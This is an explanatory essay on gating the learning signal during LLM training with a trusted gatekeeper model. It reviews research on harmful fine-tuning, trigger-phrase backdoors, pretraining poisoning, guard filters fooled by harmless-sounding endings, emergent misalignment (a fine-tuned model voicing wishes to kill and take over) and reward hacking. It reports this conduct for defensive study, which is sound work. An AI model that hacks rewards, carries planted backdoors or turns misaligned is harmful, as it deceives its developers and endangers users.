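# Where in the Training Pipeline a Trusted Model Should Gate the Learning Signal

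## How training changes a model, and where a trusted model can step in

A large language model is a program that takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. These probabilities depend on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, so the information a model can provide and the requests it refuses both result from the material and rewards its developer used.

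Developers cannot check all of that by hand. Web text is too large to read, and a company that sells fine-tuning as a service trains its model on files that customers upload. Even a small share of harmful examples can make a model unsafe. In *SafeGrad*, Yi, Li and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Google's Gemma-3-4B on 1,000 examples, 50 of which answered a harmful request. The model then gave unsafe answers to 34.9% of harmful test prompts. It still classified the sentiment of film reviews, the customer's nominal task, with about 94% accuracy, so a developer who checked only that task would have missed the problem.

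A second model that the developer trusts can intervene before bad data changes the weights of the model being trained, called the trainee. This gatekeeper acts on the learning signal, meaning whatever changes the trainee's weights during training: examples, labels, losses, rewards and gradients. Each point where the gatekeeper can block, change or scale the signal is a gate.

### One training step

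Suppose a training text contains "The capital of France is Paris". The trainee reads the first five words and gives "Paris" a probability of 0.2. The loss measures how bad that prediction was. For language models it is the negative logarithm of the correct token's probability, here −ln 0.2 ≈ 1.61, and it would be zero if the trainee had been certain of "Paris". The training program then computes the gradient, which gives for each weight how fast the loss would rise if that weight grew a little. The update moves every weight a small distance the other way:

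$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla \ell(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the weights, $\ell$ for the loss, $\nabla\ell$ for its gradient and $\eta$ for the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. After this step the trainee might give "Paris" a probability of 0.21, which would lower the loss to 1.56. Real training averages the gradient over a batch of examples and repeats the step many thousands of times.

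Training on a token changes a model more when the model gave that token a low probability. The upward push on the correct token's score is one minus its probability, so it is 0.8 for "Paris" but only 0.01 for a token to which the trainee already gave a probability of 0.99. In *GIFT* (2026), a study of fine-tuning on mathematics, tokens to which an instruction-tuned model gave low confidence supplied 79.7% of the learning signal, measured by the size of the loss. A model with safety training presumably gives harmful instructions a low probability, so a short harmful passage would affect it more than the passage's length suggests.

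A step on one example also moves the trainee's predictions on others. To a first approximation, a step that teaches output $u$ changes the log-probability of another output $o$ by

$$\Delta \log \pi(o) \approx \eta\,\nabla\log\pi(u)\cdot\nabla\log\pi(o)$$

where $\pi$ is the probability that the trainee assigns. If the two gradients point the same way, learning $u$ makes $o$ likelier; if they oppose each other, $o$ becomes less likely. *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning* (2026) takes this interaction as its basic object of study, and *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) finds that the similarity between two examples, measured through their gradients, stays relatively stable throughout training. This is how a paragraph about hiding one crime can affect answers about quite different ones.

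### Pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

In pretraining, the trainee predicts every token of a very large body of text. Supervised fine-tuning then uses pairs of prompts and responses. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) explains that the loss is the same as in pretraining. However, developers mask the prompt tokens so that the trainee learns to predict only the response, and they typically lower the learning rate by a factor of ten to a hundred.

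In reinforcement learning, the trainee writes its own response, a scorer (a model of human preferences, or an automatic check such as a unit test) turns it into a number $\Psi$, and the update is proportional to $\Psi\,\nabla\log\pi$. A positive score makes the response more likely, and a negative score makes it less likely. A gatekeeper can read an entire fine-tuning dataset before training starts, but it can't read reinforcement learning responses in advance, because the trainee writes them during training and they depend on what it has learned so far.

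Much fine-tuning research uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA). *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) describes LoRA as freezing a pretrained weight matrix $W$ and training two thin matrices, $A$ and $B$, alongside it. The layer then computes with $W + \frac{\alpha}{r}AB$, where $r$ is the width of the thin matrices and $\alpha$ is a scale. At $r = 8$, adapting a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix requires training about 65,500 numbers instead of 16.8 million. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) reports that LoRA shifts a model's token probabilities less than full fine-tuning does.

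Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, $\sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$, measures how far one probability distribution $P$ has moved from another, $Q$, and is zero when the two are identical. Which text it penalises depends on the order of the distributions. With the trainee as $P$ and a reference model (a frozen, presumably well-behaved model) as $Q$, the penalty falls on text to which the trainee gives high probability and the reference gives low probability, while swapping them penalises the trainee for text it has stopped producing.

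### One rule that contains every gate

Ordinary training and all the gates fit into a single update rule:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\, E\!\left(\sum_i w_i\,\nabla \ell(x_i,\tilde y_i;\theta_t) + \lambda\,\nabla R(\theta_t)\right)$$

$$\theta_{\text{final}} = C(\theta_T), \qquad \text{release only if } V(\theta_{\text{final}}) = 1$$

The sum runs over examples, or over single tokens for methods that work at the token level. $x_i$ is the prompt, $\tilde y_i$ is the response, which may be a replacement for the original $y_i$, and $T$ is the last step. The rule reduces to plain training with no gatekeeper when every $w_i$ is 1, the original responses are kept, $\lambda$ is 0, $E$ and $C$ do nothing, and $V$ always passes. The rule also covers reinforcement learning, with the score $\Psi$ in place of $w_i$.

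| Symbol | Gate | What the trusted model contributes |
|---|---|---|
| $w_i$, 0 or 1 for a whole example | Filtering | A verdict: keep or drop |
| $\tilde y_i$ | Relabelling | A new label or response to the same prompt |
| $w_i$, any value, per example or token | Reweighting | A score for how much the text should count |
| $w_i$, when it comes from a reward | Reward gating | A veto or a correction on the trainee's own attempts |
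| $\lambda R$ | Safety-preserving regularizer | A reference to stay near, or trusted examples |
| $E$ | Gradient editing | A trusted direction, or flags that decide where an update goes |
| $C$ | Weight correction | Weights or directions to restore after training |
| $V$ | Release test | A judgement on the finished model |

Some of these symbols are also used in training unrelated to safety. Masking a prompt token means giving it a weight of zero. *GIFT* multiplies each token's loss by a second model's confidence in that token. This raised the share of the signal that came from high-confidence tokens from 6.9%, under a comparison method without that factor, to 31.5%.

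The regularizer $R$ makes the loss protect behaviour worth keeping, which training could otherwise change. *Weight-space programming and mechanistic interpretability for model editing in particle physics* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a particle-physics model to remove one flaw disturbed another behaviour, and concludes that "gradient descent can change any behavior the loss does not protect." Developers do not always use $R$. Lambert notes that many adaptations of reinforcement learning code for reasoning models turn the KL penalty off entirely.

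The order of operations inside the bracket varies slightly between methods. Yi and colleagues' defence, SafeGrad, edits only the gradient of the customer's data, then adds the regularizer's gradient.

### One mixed example at every gate

Suppose a customer's dataset contains a request for a Python function that summarizes server logs. The response gives 300 tokens of correct code, then an 80-token paragraph on deleting the log entries that would expose a break-in.

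A filter must keep or discard the whole response. If it flags the example, the trainee loses the coding lesson, and if it misses the example, the trainee learns the paragraph at full strength. With relabelling, the trusted model answers the same prompt itself, so the trainee gets a coding lesson without the paragraph but also learns any bugs the trusted model writes.

Token weights can treat parts of a response differently. *Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning* (2025) applies a guard model (a classifier that labels text as safe or unsafe) to the response as it grows, and scores each chunk's safety from 0 to 1. The score multiplies the ordinary loss, and one minus the score multiplies a KL penalty that keeps the trainee close to the reference model. If the code scores 0.95 and the paragraph 0.05, the trainee imitates the code almost fully but barely imitates the paragraph,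 where the KL penalty keeps it close to the reference model instead. The method therefore uses two gates, the token weights $w_i$ and the regularizer $\lambda R$. With only a regularizer, the trainee would learn from all 380 tokens, with a steady pull toward trusted behaviour, such as the reference model's refusals on a set of harmful prompts.

Gradient projection changes the update and leaves the text as it is. It compares the direction in which the batch would push the weights with the direction from trusted safety examples, and removes the part of the batch's update that opposes the safety direction. Most of that part should come from the flagged paragraph. Gradient routing directs the flagged paragraph's update to a reserved set of parameters, which the developer deletes after training.

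By the time a weight correction is applied, the trainee has learned both the code and the paragraph. *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes one such correction, Safe LoRA, which projects the fine-tuning update onto a "safety subspace" computed from the difference between an aligned and an unaligned version of the same model. The release test changes no weights. The finished model is asked how to hide a break-in, and its release is blocked if it explains how, but the developer still has to find out which example caused the failure.

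In reinforcement learning, the trainee itself would have written the paragraph. Screening gives that attempt a weight of zero, so the trainee learns nothing from it. A penalty gives it a negative weight. One score usually covers the whole response, so the penalty also pushes the trainee away from the good code.

### Sorting gates by what they act on

The choice of gate can matter even when the same model does the scoring. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) pretrained small models of 124 million parameters and used one fixed toxicity scorer in several ways: to drop documents, to scale the loss, or to tag each sentence as good or bad so that the model could learn from both kinds but generate only the good kind. Tagging, a relative of relabelling, cut the average toxicity of generated text from 0.0141 under standard training to 0.0011 and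 gave the best trade-off between toxicity and general ability. When the goal was clean Python style, filtering led to a lower rate of violations than tagging. The scorers used in training also graded the results, so the comparison misses anything they cannot detect.

Surveys mostly sort defences by when they are applied. Huang and colleagues distinguish an alignment stage, before the customer's data arrives; a fine-tuning stage, while the trainee learns from that data; and a post-fine-tuning stage, which repairs the result. Recent papers still sort by stage. *Surgery* (2026) uses four types, and *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026) uses three. This scheme suits a developer who wants to know when to act, but it hides too much for someone choosing among gates. The fine-tuning stage of Huang and colleagues includes distance penalties, mixed-in safety examples, changed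 system prompts and data filters, which have little in common except their timing. The scheme also puts Vaccine and LAT in the first and last stages respectively, although the two defences have exactly the same mathematical formulation.

Researchers also label the same defence differently. Huang and colleagues classify Lisa, a method that alternates between customer data and safety data, as a fine-tuning defence, while Wang and Luan classify it as an alignment-stage defence. Wang and Luan also list PEFTGuard as a safeguard during training, but it classifies an adapter's weights to detect a planted backdoor, which makes it a release test in terms of the update rule. Defences that harden the model before fine-tuning change only the starting weights $\theta_0$, so they don't gate the learning signal.

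Sorting methods by object also makes it easier to see when one method's failure is relevant to others. *Safety Anchor* (2026) groups defences by whether they constrain the weights, the gradient direction or the internal representation. In its experiments, a model was trained on harmful data with a limit on how far its weights could move. The harmful score rose sharply between steps 60 and 600, although the weight distance stayed stable. That result is relevant to every defence that relies on weight distance, whichever stage it belongs to.

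A guess from the outside about what a defence acts on can be wrong. *Shifting the Gradient* (2026) compares two defences used during fine-tuning on data that teaches an "evil" persona. Preventative steering adds the persona's direction to the model's internal activations, and part of its protection depends on the gradient along that direction. Inoculation prompting adds an instruction that asks for the trait, and its protection does not depend on that part of the gradient. The model's score for evil expression was 90.0 with no defence, 1.2 with inoculation prompting, and 1.1 with inoculation prompting when that part of the gradient was also removed.

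### What "trusted" means

A developer trusts a gatekeeper when it believes that nobody has poisoned the gatekeeper's own training and that the gatekeeper is not working against the developer, for instance by passing examples that it recognizes as harmful. A trusted gatekeeper need not be capable. The toxicity scorer that Korbak and colleagues used was a classifier with 124 million parameters, which is small by current standards. A moderation model that Huang and colleagues tested missed 7.71% of harmful examples and wrongly flagged 3.64% of harmless ones.

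A guard model's size is a poor guide to how well it detects harmful examples. On a dataset of only harmful examples, *Shape it Up!* found that the 2-billion-parameter Granite Guardian missed 3%, while the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 missed 18%. The paper suggests that the two models may have learned different definitions of "unsafe", which would be an ordinary mismatch and not a sign of sabotage.

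Some gates don't require the trusted model to classify anything. SafeGrad's trusted model is the original aligned model, frozen before the customer's data arrived, and its trusted data is a set of 100 safety examples. The frozen model only supplies its usual output probabilities, and the developer relies on those being good.

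## Deciding what the gate has to stop

A developer choosing a gate needs to know who controls the training data, who runs the training, and what the gatekeeper can inspect before the weights change. The answers differ for a customer's upload, a web page a stranger planted, and a response the trainee wrote. A gate that works well in one of these cases may have nothing to act on in another.

### Customers who upload data

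On a fine-tuning service, the customer controls the data and the provider runs the training. The provider can read the whole dataset before training and keeps the weights, so it can use any gate that works on supervised training.

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) tested how much damage a malicious customer could do by fine-tuning a model. They uploaded ten harmful requests with harmful answers to OpenAI's service for GPT-3.5 Turbo, where the only training setting they could choose was the number of passes over the data. They used GPT-4 to score the harmfulness of the model's answers to 330 prohibited requests. The share of answers with the most harmful score rose from 1.8% to 88.8%, at a cost of less than $0.20. Training Llama-2-7b-Chat on ten examples for only five gradient steps raised the share from 0.3% to 50.0%.

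This is the easiest case for a filter, because the harm is written in the examples. When Qi and colleagues repeated the attack with 100 harmful examples, their GPT-4 judge flagged all of them. They then wrote ten examples that contained no harmful content but gave the model a new identity as an "Absolutely Obedient Agent" and taught it to begin harmless answers by affirming its obedience. Neither OpenAI's moderation tool nor the GPT-4 judge flagged any of these. After training, the model gave the most harmful kind of answer to 87.3% of test requests that addressed it by its new name, up from 0%. So even if every training example looks safe, a provider can't conclude that the trained model will be safe.

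Testing the finished model can fail too. Qi and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on 100 harmful examples whose requests contained three "magic words", along with 100 refusals of harmful requests without those words. The resulting model gave the most harmful kind of answer to 4.2% of ordinary test requests, but to 63.3% when the researchers added the words.

Honest customers can also erode safety, though usually by less. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the same two models for one pass on Alpaca and Dolly, two widely used datasets of ordinary instructions. With Alpaca, the share of answers rated most harmful rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2. Qi and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may have undone some of the models' safety training, or that learning to be more helpful conflicts with refusing. In further Llama-2 tests, higher learning rates and smaller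 batches generally increased the loss of safety, so a provider's training settings can add to the problem.

These models are old, but *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) found that fine-tuning newer open models on harmless data also made them more harmful, with little loss of capability. A filter can't do much about this, because no single example is bad. The provider needs a gate that preserves the trainee's refusals during training, or a test that detects when it has lost them.

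### A few planted documents

The magic words trigger a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a chosen trigger. An outsider can try to plant one by publishing text that a developer later collects from the web. The developer runs the training and holds the whole corpus, but neither it nor the gatekeeper knows the trigger.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested how many documents such an attack needs by pretraining 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The training data included 100, 250 or 500 documents in which gibberish followed a trigger phrase. With 250 documents, models of every size produced gibberish after the trigger, but 100 were not enough. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

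Fine-tuning gave a similar result. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

This makes percentages a poor measure of safety. Suppose a developer accepts any corpus in which at most 0.001% of the tokens are poisoned. The poisoned documents in the pretraining experiment averaged 1,680 tokens, so a 600-million-parameter model trained on 12 billion tokens could receive about 71 of them, fewer than the 100 with which the attack failed. A 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens could receive about 1,550, roughly six times as many as the attack needed. A gatekeeper's recall (the share of harmful items it catches) can mislead in the same way. A gatekeeper that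 catches 95% of poisoned documents still lets 250 through if an attacker plants 5,000. The developer has to estimate how many documents an attacker could plant and how many would get past the gate.

It is less clear why the extra clean text doesn't undo the poisoning. Souly and colleagues point out that larger models learn from fewer examples, and suspect that a model needs a certain number of successive updates on poisoned text to learn the backdoor. Clean text also rarely contains the trigger, so training on it presumably does little to correct the model's response to the trigger. Clean training did slowly weaken another of their backdoors, one that made the model switch from English to German.

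Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor would survive the training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. Hu, Hu and colleagues have since shown in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) that a backdoor from pretraining can survive clean fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and persists more strongly in larger models. They used the same amount of pretraining text for every model, so their experiment doesn't show whether a fixed number of poisoned documents is also enough for more complex behaviour.

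Adding clean data can even strengthen a poisoning attack. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They then trained the original model on 5,000 of these lists, which contained no German words, and it never answered in German. When they added 100,000 ordinary lists, most of them for users with other names, the trained model answered in German on 72.0% of prompts that mentioned Michael and on no others.

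Their explanation is that the number task and the name always appear together in the poisoned lists, so a model trained on those alone connects German with the task. The clean lists show the same task without the German influence, which leaves the name as the distinguishing feature. Clarke and colleagues still needed a minimum number of poisoned examples, but their result means that a developer who trains a test model on a suspicious batch alone could approve data that is harmful in the full mixture. Reading the examples individually would not help either, since each is just a list of numbers.

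### Narrow data with broad effects

In emergent misalignment, training on a narrow flawed task causes harmful behaviour in unrelated areas. The data can come from a customer or from the developer itself. Whoever runs the training can read every example, but the broad behaviour doesn't appear in any of them.

Betley and colleagues first demonstrated this in 2025 by fine-tuning GPT-4o to answer ordinary coding requests with code that contained hidden security flaws. The model then expressed a willingness to kill people and a desire to take over the world when asked questions unrelated to code. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), training on secure code or on insecure code framed as educational did not have this effect. A filter that only looks for insecure code would treat the educational version and the harmful one alike.

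The effect is real, but it is unclear how common it is. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that Betley and colleagues' best-known figure, 20% misaligned answers, came from eight questions chosen afterwards because they showed interesting behaviour. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6%. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, but only 2 of the 12 open models they tested showed it consistently, and both had more than 200 billion parameters.

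Model size can't be the whole explanation, though. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg et al., 2025) cites experiments that produced emergent misalignment in models with only 0.5 billion parameters, and a case in which the training data expressed nothing worse than unpopular aesthetic preferences. The risk probably also depends on the dataset and training method, so a provider can't rule it out just because its model is small or the data looks harmless.

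A provider may be able to stop training before a model becomes misaligned and still keep most of the task skill. In one of Schreiber and Goldstein's runs, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93.3% of the coding task by step 8 of 40, before misalignment appeared. Across the runs that became misaligned, stopping at the last safe checkpoint kept an average of 93% of the task skill. To find that checkpoint, a provider has to test the model during training on questions unrelated to the task.

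### A trainee that produces its own bad signal

In reinforcement learning, the developer usually controls the tasks, the scorer and the training run, and there may be no attacker. The bad signal comes from reward hacking, in which the trainee gets a high reward by exploiting a flaw in the task instead of doing it. Kaczér and colleagues mention reports of this during the training of OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model.

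The gatekeeper can read each attempt and its score before the update, but later attempts can adapt to its verdicts. If the developer penalizes every reward hack the gatekeeper flags, the hacks it misses still receive full reward, and training makes them more likely. Customer data doesn't adapt like this during a run, although a customer can revise an upload and try again.

### Once the weights are released

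All of these gates work only if the defender runs the training. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can fine-tune them with the plain update rule and leave out the filter, the regularizer and the release test. The original developer can then influence the outcome only through the weights it released.

Researchers have tried to harden weights so that later harmful training fails. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga et al., 2026) sorts fifteen such defences into two strategies. Anchoring tries to stop the model from learning harmful behaviour, while self-destruction tries to make harmful training ruin the model's general ability. In both, the developer prepares the model for a limited attack, such as a few simulated training steps, and the attacker can respond by training for longer.

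Zloczower and colleagues applied six defences to four open models and fine-tuned each defended model on 9,000 harmful examples for three passes, at three learning rates. In all 72 runs with a defence, the model became more harmful, by an average of 0.372 on a scale from 0 to 1. On Llama-3.1-8B at the highest learning rate, the defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended model finished at 0.528.

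The best result came from a defence called VAA on Zephyr-7B, where harmfulness never exceeded 0.069. But VAA also lowered the model's starting capability score from 0.664 to 0.425. The attack lasted three passes, and VAA might fail under a longer one.

Hossain and colleagues let the attacker choose the method and its settings. They ran nine kinds of attack on 21 open models, five of them hardened, and counted only attacks that left the model with at least 90% of its score on a test of knowledge and reasoning. Every model reached a harmfulness score above 0.74 on the same 0-to-1 benchmark. Hardening helped against a much weaker attack, limited to 64 training steps and 2% harmful data. When tuned for that attack, a defence called Booster reduced the harmfulness of Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. Against a full-strength attack, neither of the two defences tuned this way kept any model below 0.82.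 Hardening might therefore be useful on a fine-tuning service, where the provider can limit the number of steps and add other gates.

*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) reports a more hopeful result. Its method, PATCHER, simulates hundreds of steps of harmful fine-tuning, records how the weights moved, and trains the model to answer safely even with that movement added to its weights. The test attack fine-tuned a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 200 harmful examples and 800 mathematics problems. Afterwards, the model trained with PATCHER complied with 18.2% of harmful requests on one benchmark, compared with 56.0% for a model that had only ordinary safety fine-tuning. When the harmful examples came from an unfamiliar dataset, the rates rose to 71.4% and 76.1%. The protection also weakened as the attack dataset grew. Since the attacker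 chooses the dataset, the smaller improvement is probably the better guide for developers.

These tests mostly concern models that have learned to refuse. Hossain and colleagues did not test models that never learned the dangerous knowledge, so their results don't rule out lasting protection from gates during pretraining.

The table lists the gates that can in principle act on each threat.

| Threat | Gates that can act on it | Main difficulty |
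|---|---|---|
| Openly harmful upload | Filtering, relabelling, reweighting, regularizer, gradient editing, weight correction, release test | The customer may disguise the data or hide the behaviour behind a trigger |
| Honest upload that erodes safety | Regularizer, gradient projection, weight correction, release test | No single example is harmful |
| A few poisoned documents in a large corpus | Filtering, relabelling, reweighting, gradient routing | A few hundred missed documents can be enough, and a release test is unlikely to contain the trigger |
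| Narrow data that causes emergent misalignment | Regularizer, gradient projection, weight correction, release test; filtering or relabelling if the gatekeeper recognizes the narrow flaw | The broad harm does not appear in the examples |
| Reward hacking | Reward gating, regularizer, release test | The trainee can learn hacks that the gatekeeper misses |
| Harmful fine-tuning of released weights | None; only protection built in before release | The attacker runs the training and decides how long it lasts |

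## Removing examples before training

Filtering is the easiest gate to add because the training code stays the same. The gatekeeper scores every example, a script drops those that score above a threshold the developer sets, and the trainee learns from the rest.

A lower threshold removes more harmful examples, which raises recall, but it also removes more harmless ones. A developer needs to measure precision, the share of removed examples that were harmful, as well as recall, because removing the whole dataset would achieve perfect recall.

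### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of pretraining

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) tested whether filtering the training data could keep a model from learning about biological threats. They measured this with WMDP-Bio, a public set of fairly harmless multiple-choice biology questions used as a proxy for dangerous knowledge.

Their filter has two stages. The first is a blocklist of 6,178 scientific terms, which a language model extracted from about 15,000 relevant papers. Documents with fewer than two of these terms go straight into the training set. The rest go to the second stage, a small text classifier trained on 198,184 labelled documents. Searching for words takes little computation, and the classifier only has to process about one document in twelve. Building the filter and running it on all the data took 0.83% as much computation as training the model.

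O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. Their strictest filter skipped the classifier and dropped every document that the blocklist flagged. On a version of WMDP-Bio that hides the answer options, accuracy fell from 36.3% without a filter to 24.4%, about the same as guessing. With the options visible, accuracy fell from 43.0% to 35.4%, still above chance. The model's average on four tests of general ability barely changed, from 56.1% to 55.5%.

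The strict filter also threw away a lot of harmless text. On a labelled test set, the blocklist had a precision of 44.02% and a recall of 98.21%, and it removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents. If the same precision and recall held for those documents, the share of harmful text $s$ would follow from counting the harmful documents removed in two ways:

$$\underbrace{0.4402 \times 8.42\%}_{\text{precision} \times \text{share removed}} = 3.71\% = \underbrace{0.9821 \times s}_{\text{recall} \times \text{share harmful}} \quad\Rightarrow\quad s \approx 3.8\%$$

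The other 4.7% of documents would be harmless text that the blocklist removes. In a corpus of 410 million documents, it would have removed about 15 million harmful documents and 19 million harmless ones, and missed about 280,000 harmful ones.

These figures are rough, because precision depends on how common harmful text is. Harmful documents made up 36% of the test set, and many of the harmless ones were biology papers, which a blocklist of biology terms can easily flag by mistake. Ordinary web text contains far less of either. When O'Brien and colleagues used both stages with a more lenient classifier, the filter removed only 0.94% of pretraining documents. If that were the true share of harmful text, the blocklist would have a precision of about 11% and would remove harmless text amounting to 7.5% of the corpus. A developer can measure how much harmless text is actually lost by labelling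 a random sample of the removed documents.

The missed documents evidently did not teach the model much, although 250 planted documents were enough to create a backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiments. The difference is probably that the planted documents all teach the same simple response, while each scientific paper contains different facts.

#### Resistance to later fine-tuning

Filtering held up much better against later training than the hardening defences in the previous section. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of biothreat-related text, more than ten times as much as the post-training defences they compared could resist. Fine-tuning on harmless text also failed to restore the knowledge, though it quickly defeated Circuit Breaking, a defence that scrambles a trained model's internal activations on dangerous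 topics. A filtered model has little hidden knowledge to recover, so an attacker has to teach it the subject.

O'Brien and colleagues point out that 10,000 steps is not many for an attacker who can already run 100. They expect good training data to be harder to get, and note that the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make. But a well-funded attacker could pay that, and nobody knows how much data would be enough.

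Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using harmful text that someone puts in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models answered questions well when given a passage containing the answers. Adding Circuit Breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage. A developer whose model can search the web therefore gets less protection from a pretraining filter than tests without such passages suggest.

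The results may not apply to other kinds of harm. O'Brien and colleagues cite studies in which models pretrained without toxic text were sometimes easier to attack after safety training than models pretrained with it. They suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small set of documents, but not for tendencies such as being rude or complying with harmful requests, which need no special knowledge.

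### Filtering a customer's data with a guard model

A provider can filter fine-tuning data with a guard model. *Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning* tested this on a dataset of only harmful examples. Two guard models each removed the examples they flagged, and the researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on what was left. They then gave the model harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard test set, and measured the share of responses that GPT-4o judged safe. In another test, they added a harmless-sounding ending to each harmful response, which misled the guard model.

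| Filter | Harmful examples missed | Safe responses on AdvBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 3.27% |
| Granite Guardian, misleading endings added | 34% | 14.81% |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 18% | 56.35% |
| Granite Guardian (2B) | 3% | 79.23% |
| Original model, not fine-tuned | – | 90.19% |

Removing two-thirds of the harmful examples restored only about 12 percentage points of safety. Reducing the share missed from 18% to 3% restored almost twice as much. The rows don't form a clean curve, because the guard models missed different examples and the misleading endings changed the text itself. Still, a provider facing a malicious customer can't count on a mediocre filter for even moderate protection.

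The misleading endings work because the guard model gives one verdict on the whole response, a weakness that token-level weights avoid.

The filter matters less when the customer is mostly honest. The same researchers mixed nine parts mathematics problems with one part harmful examples and one part trusted safety examples. The fine-tuned model gave safe responses to 89.50% of AdvBench requests without a filter and 94.23% with Granite Guardian as the filter, so most of the safety on AdvBench seems to have come from the trusted examples. The filter helped more on a second set of harmful requests, raising the safety score from 73.94% to 83.33%, and it didn't reduce the model's accuracy on mathematics.

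Dropping more data does not make up for a poor scorer. The researchers also tried SEAL, a method that learns to rank examples using trusted data, and used it to discard the lowest-ranked 20% of the customer's file. Only 10% of that file was harmful, so a good ranking would have removed all of it. The resulting model gave safe responses to 15.77% of AdvBench requests. SEAL was at some disadvantage because it did not train on the trusted examples, but its ranking must also have left harmful examples in the file.

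### Scoring an example by its effect on the trainee

A guard model classifies an example by its content, so it can miss harmless-looking text that would make the trainee worse and flag alarming text that would change it little. Several methods instead estimate how an example would affect the specific trainee. They all need access to the trainee's internal activations or gradients, so they suit a provider that runs its own training, not someone who rents a model through an API.

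#### Projection onto a trait

A persona vector is a direction in a model's internal activations that corresponds to a trait, such as malice or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Researchers usually find it by comparing the model's average activations when it shows the trait and when it does not. To score a training example with prompt $x$ and response $y$, the developer has the trainee write its own response $y'$ to the same prompt and computes

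$$s = v \cdot \left[a(x,y) - a(x,y')\right]$$

where $v$ is the persona vector and $a$ is the activation at a chosen layer. Suppose the training response measures 3.0 along the malice direction, but the trainee's own response already measures 2.8. The score is only 0.2, because the example teaches the trainee little that is new. A milder response at 1.5 gets a score of 2.0 if the trainee's own response measures −0.5.

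A version that needs less compute, called a vector filter, leaves out the trainee's own response and uses $v \cdot a(x,y)$ alone. It would wrongly rank the first example as the worse of the two.

#### Influence estimates

An influence function estimates how some measured behaviour $\phi$ would change if a training example $z$ counted slightly more:

$$I(z) = -\nabla\phi^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell(z)$$

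This is close to the product of two gradients that the first section used to explain how learning one output affects another. The new part is the Hessian $H$, a matrix that describes how the training loss curves around the current weights. Its inverse gives more importance to directions in which the weights can move without raising the loss much. If $\phi$ is the loss on a harmful answer, a negative score means the example makes that answer more likely.

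Measuring influence on a single answer tends to pick out training examples that merely share its wording. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) examined an answer about violent revenge that also mentioned identity checks and privacy. The standard method traced it to training examples about topics like legal terms and tax relief. When they measured influence on the strength of the "evil" persona vector instead of on the answer's loss, the method found examples about oppression, conspiracy theories and crime.

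They then compared the methods on four datasets that cause emergent misalignment, each half harmless and half flawed. They ranked the examples, removed the worst and retrained the model. Their combination of influence and persona vectors worked best on all four datasets. Projection was competitive when the flawed data resembled the trait, as with bad medical advice. It was less reliable on math problems containing mistakes, and the vector filter sometimes failed to find the harmful examples at all.

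The insecure-code dataset shows why ranking examples by influence can be useful even when a model seems fine. Training on the whole dataset gave the model an "evil" score of about 1 out of 100. Training only on the most influential examples raised the score roughly tenfold. The rest of the data had masked most of the harmful examples' effect.

Influence estimates are slow, however. On 1,000 examples, the vector filter took 57 seconds, the full projection 142 seconds and a standard influence function 1,161 seconds, not counting the time to prepare the inverse Hessian. At those speeds, scoring O'Brien and colleagues' 410 million pretraining documents would take about nine months with the vector filter and 15 years with influence functions. A developer could spread the work over many machines, but these methods are much better suited to fine-tuning datasets.

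The vector filter did well on real data. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2-7B on conversations written by volunteers, 2–3% of which were toxic. Fine-tuning raised the model's score on a test of instruction following from 38 to 67 and its "evil" score from 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5% of conversations that the filter ranked safest gave the same instruction-following score and an "evil" score of 0.8. However, the dataset must have been highly redundant for that test, and a specialised customer dataset might not remain useful after such a large cut.

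#### Gradient statistics

Persona vectors and influence functions both require the developer to specify which behaviour to look for. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GradSentry*, look for backdoor examples without knowing the trigger or the behaviour. They use each example's gradient only to decide whether to drop that example, and do not edit the training update.

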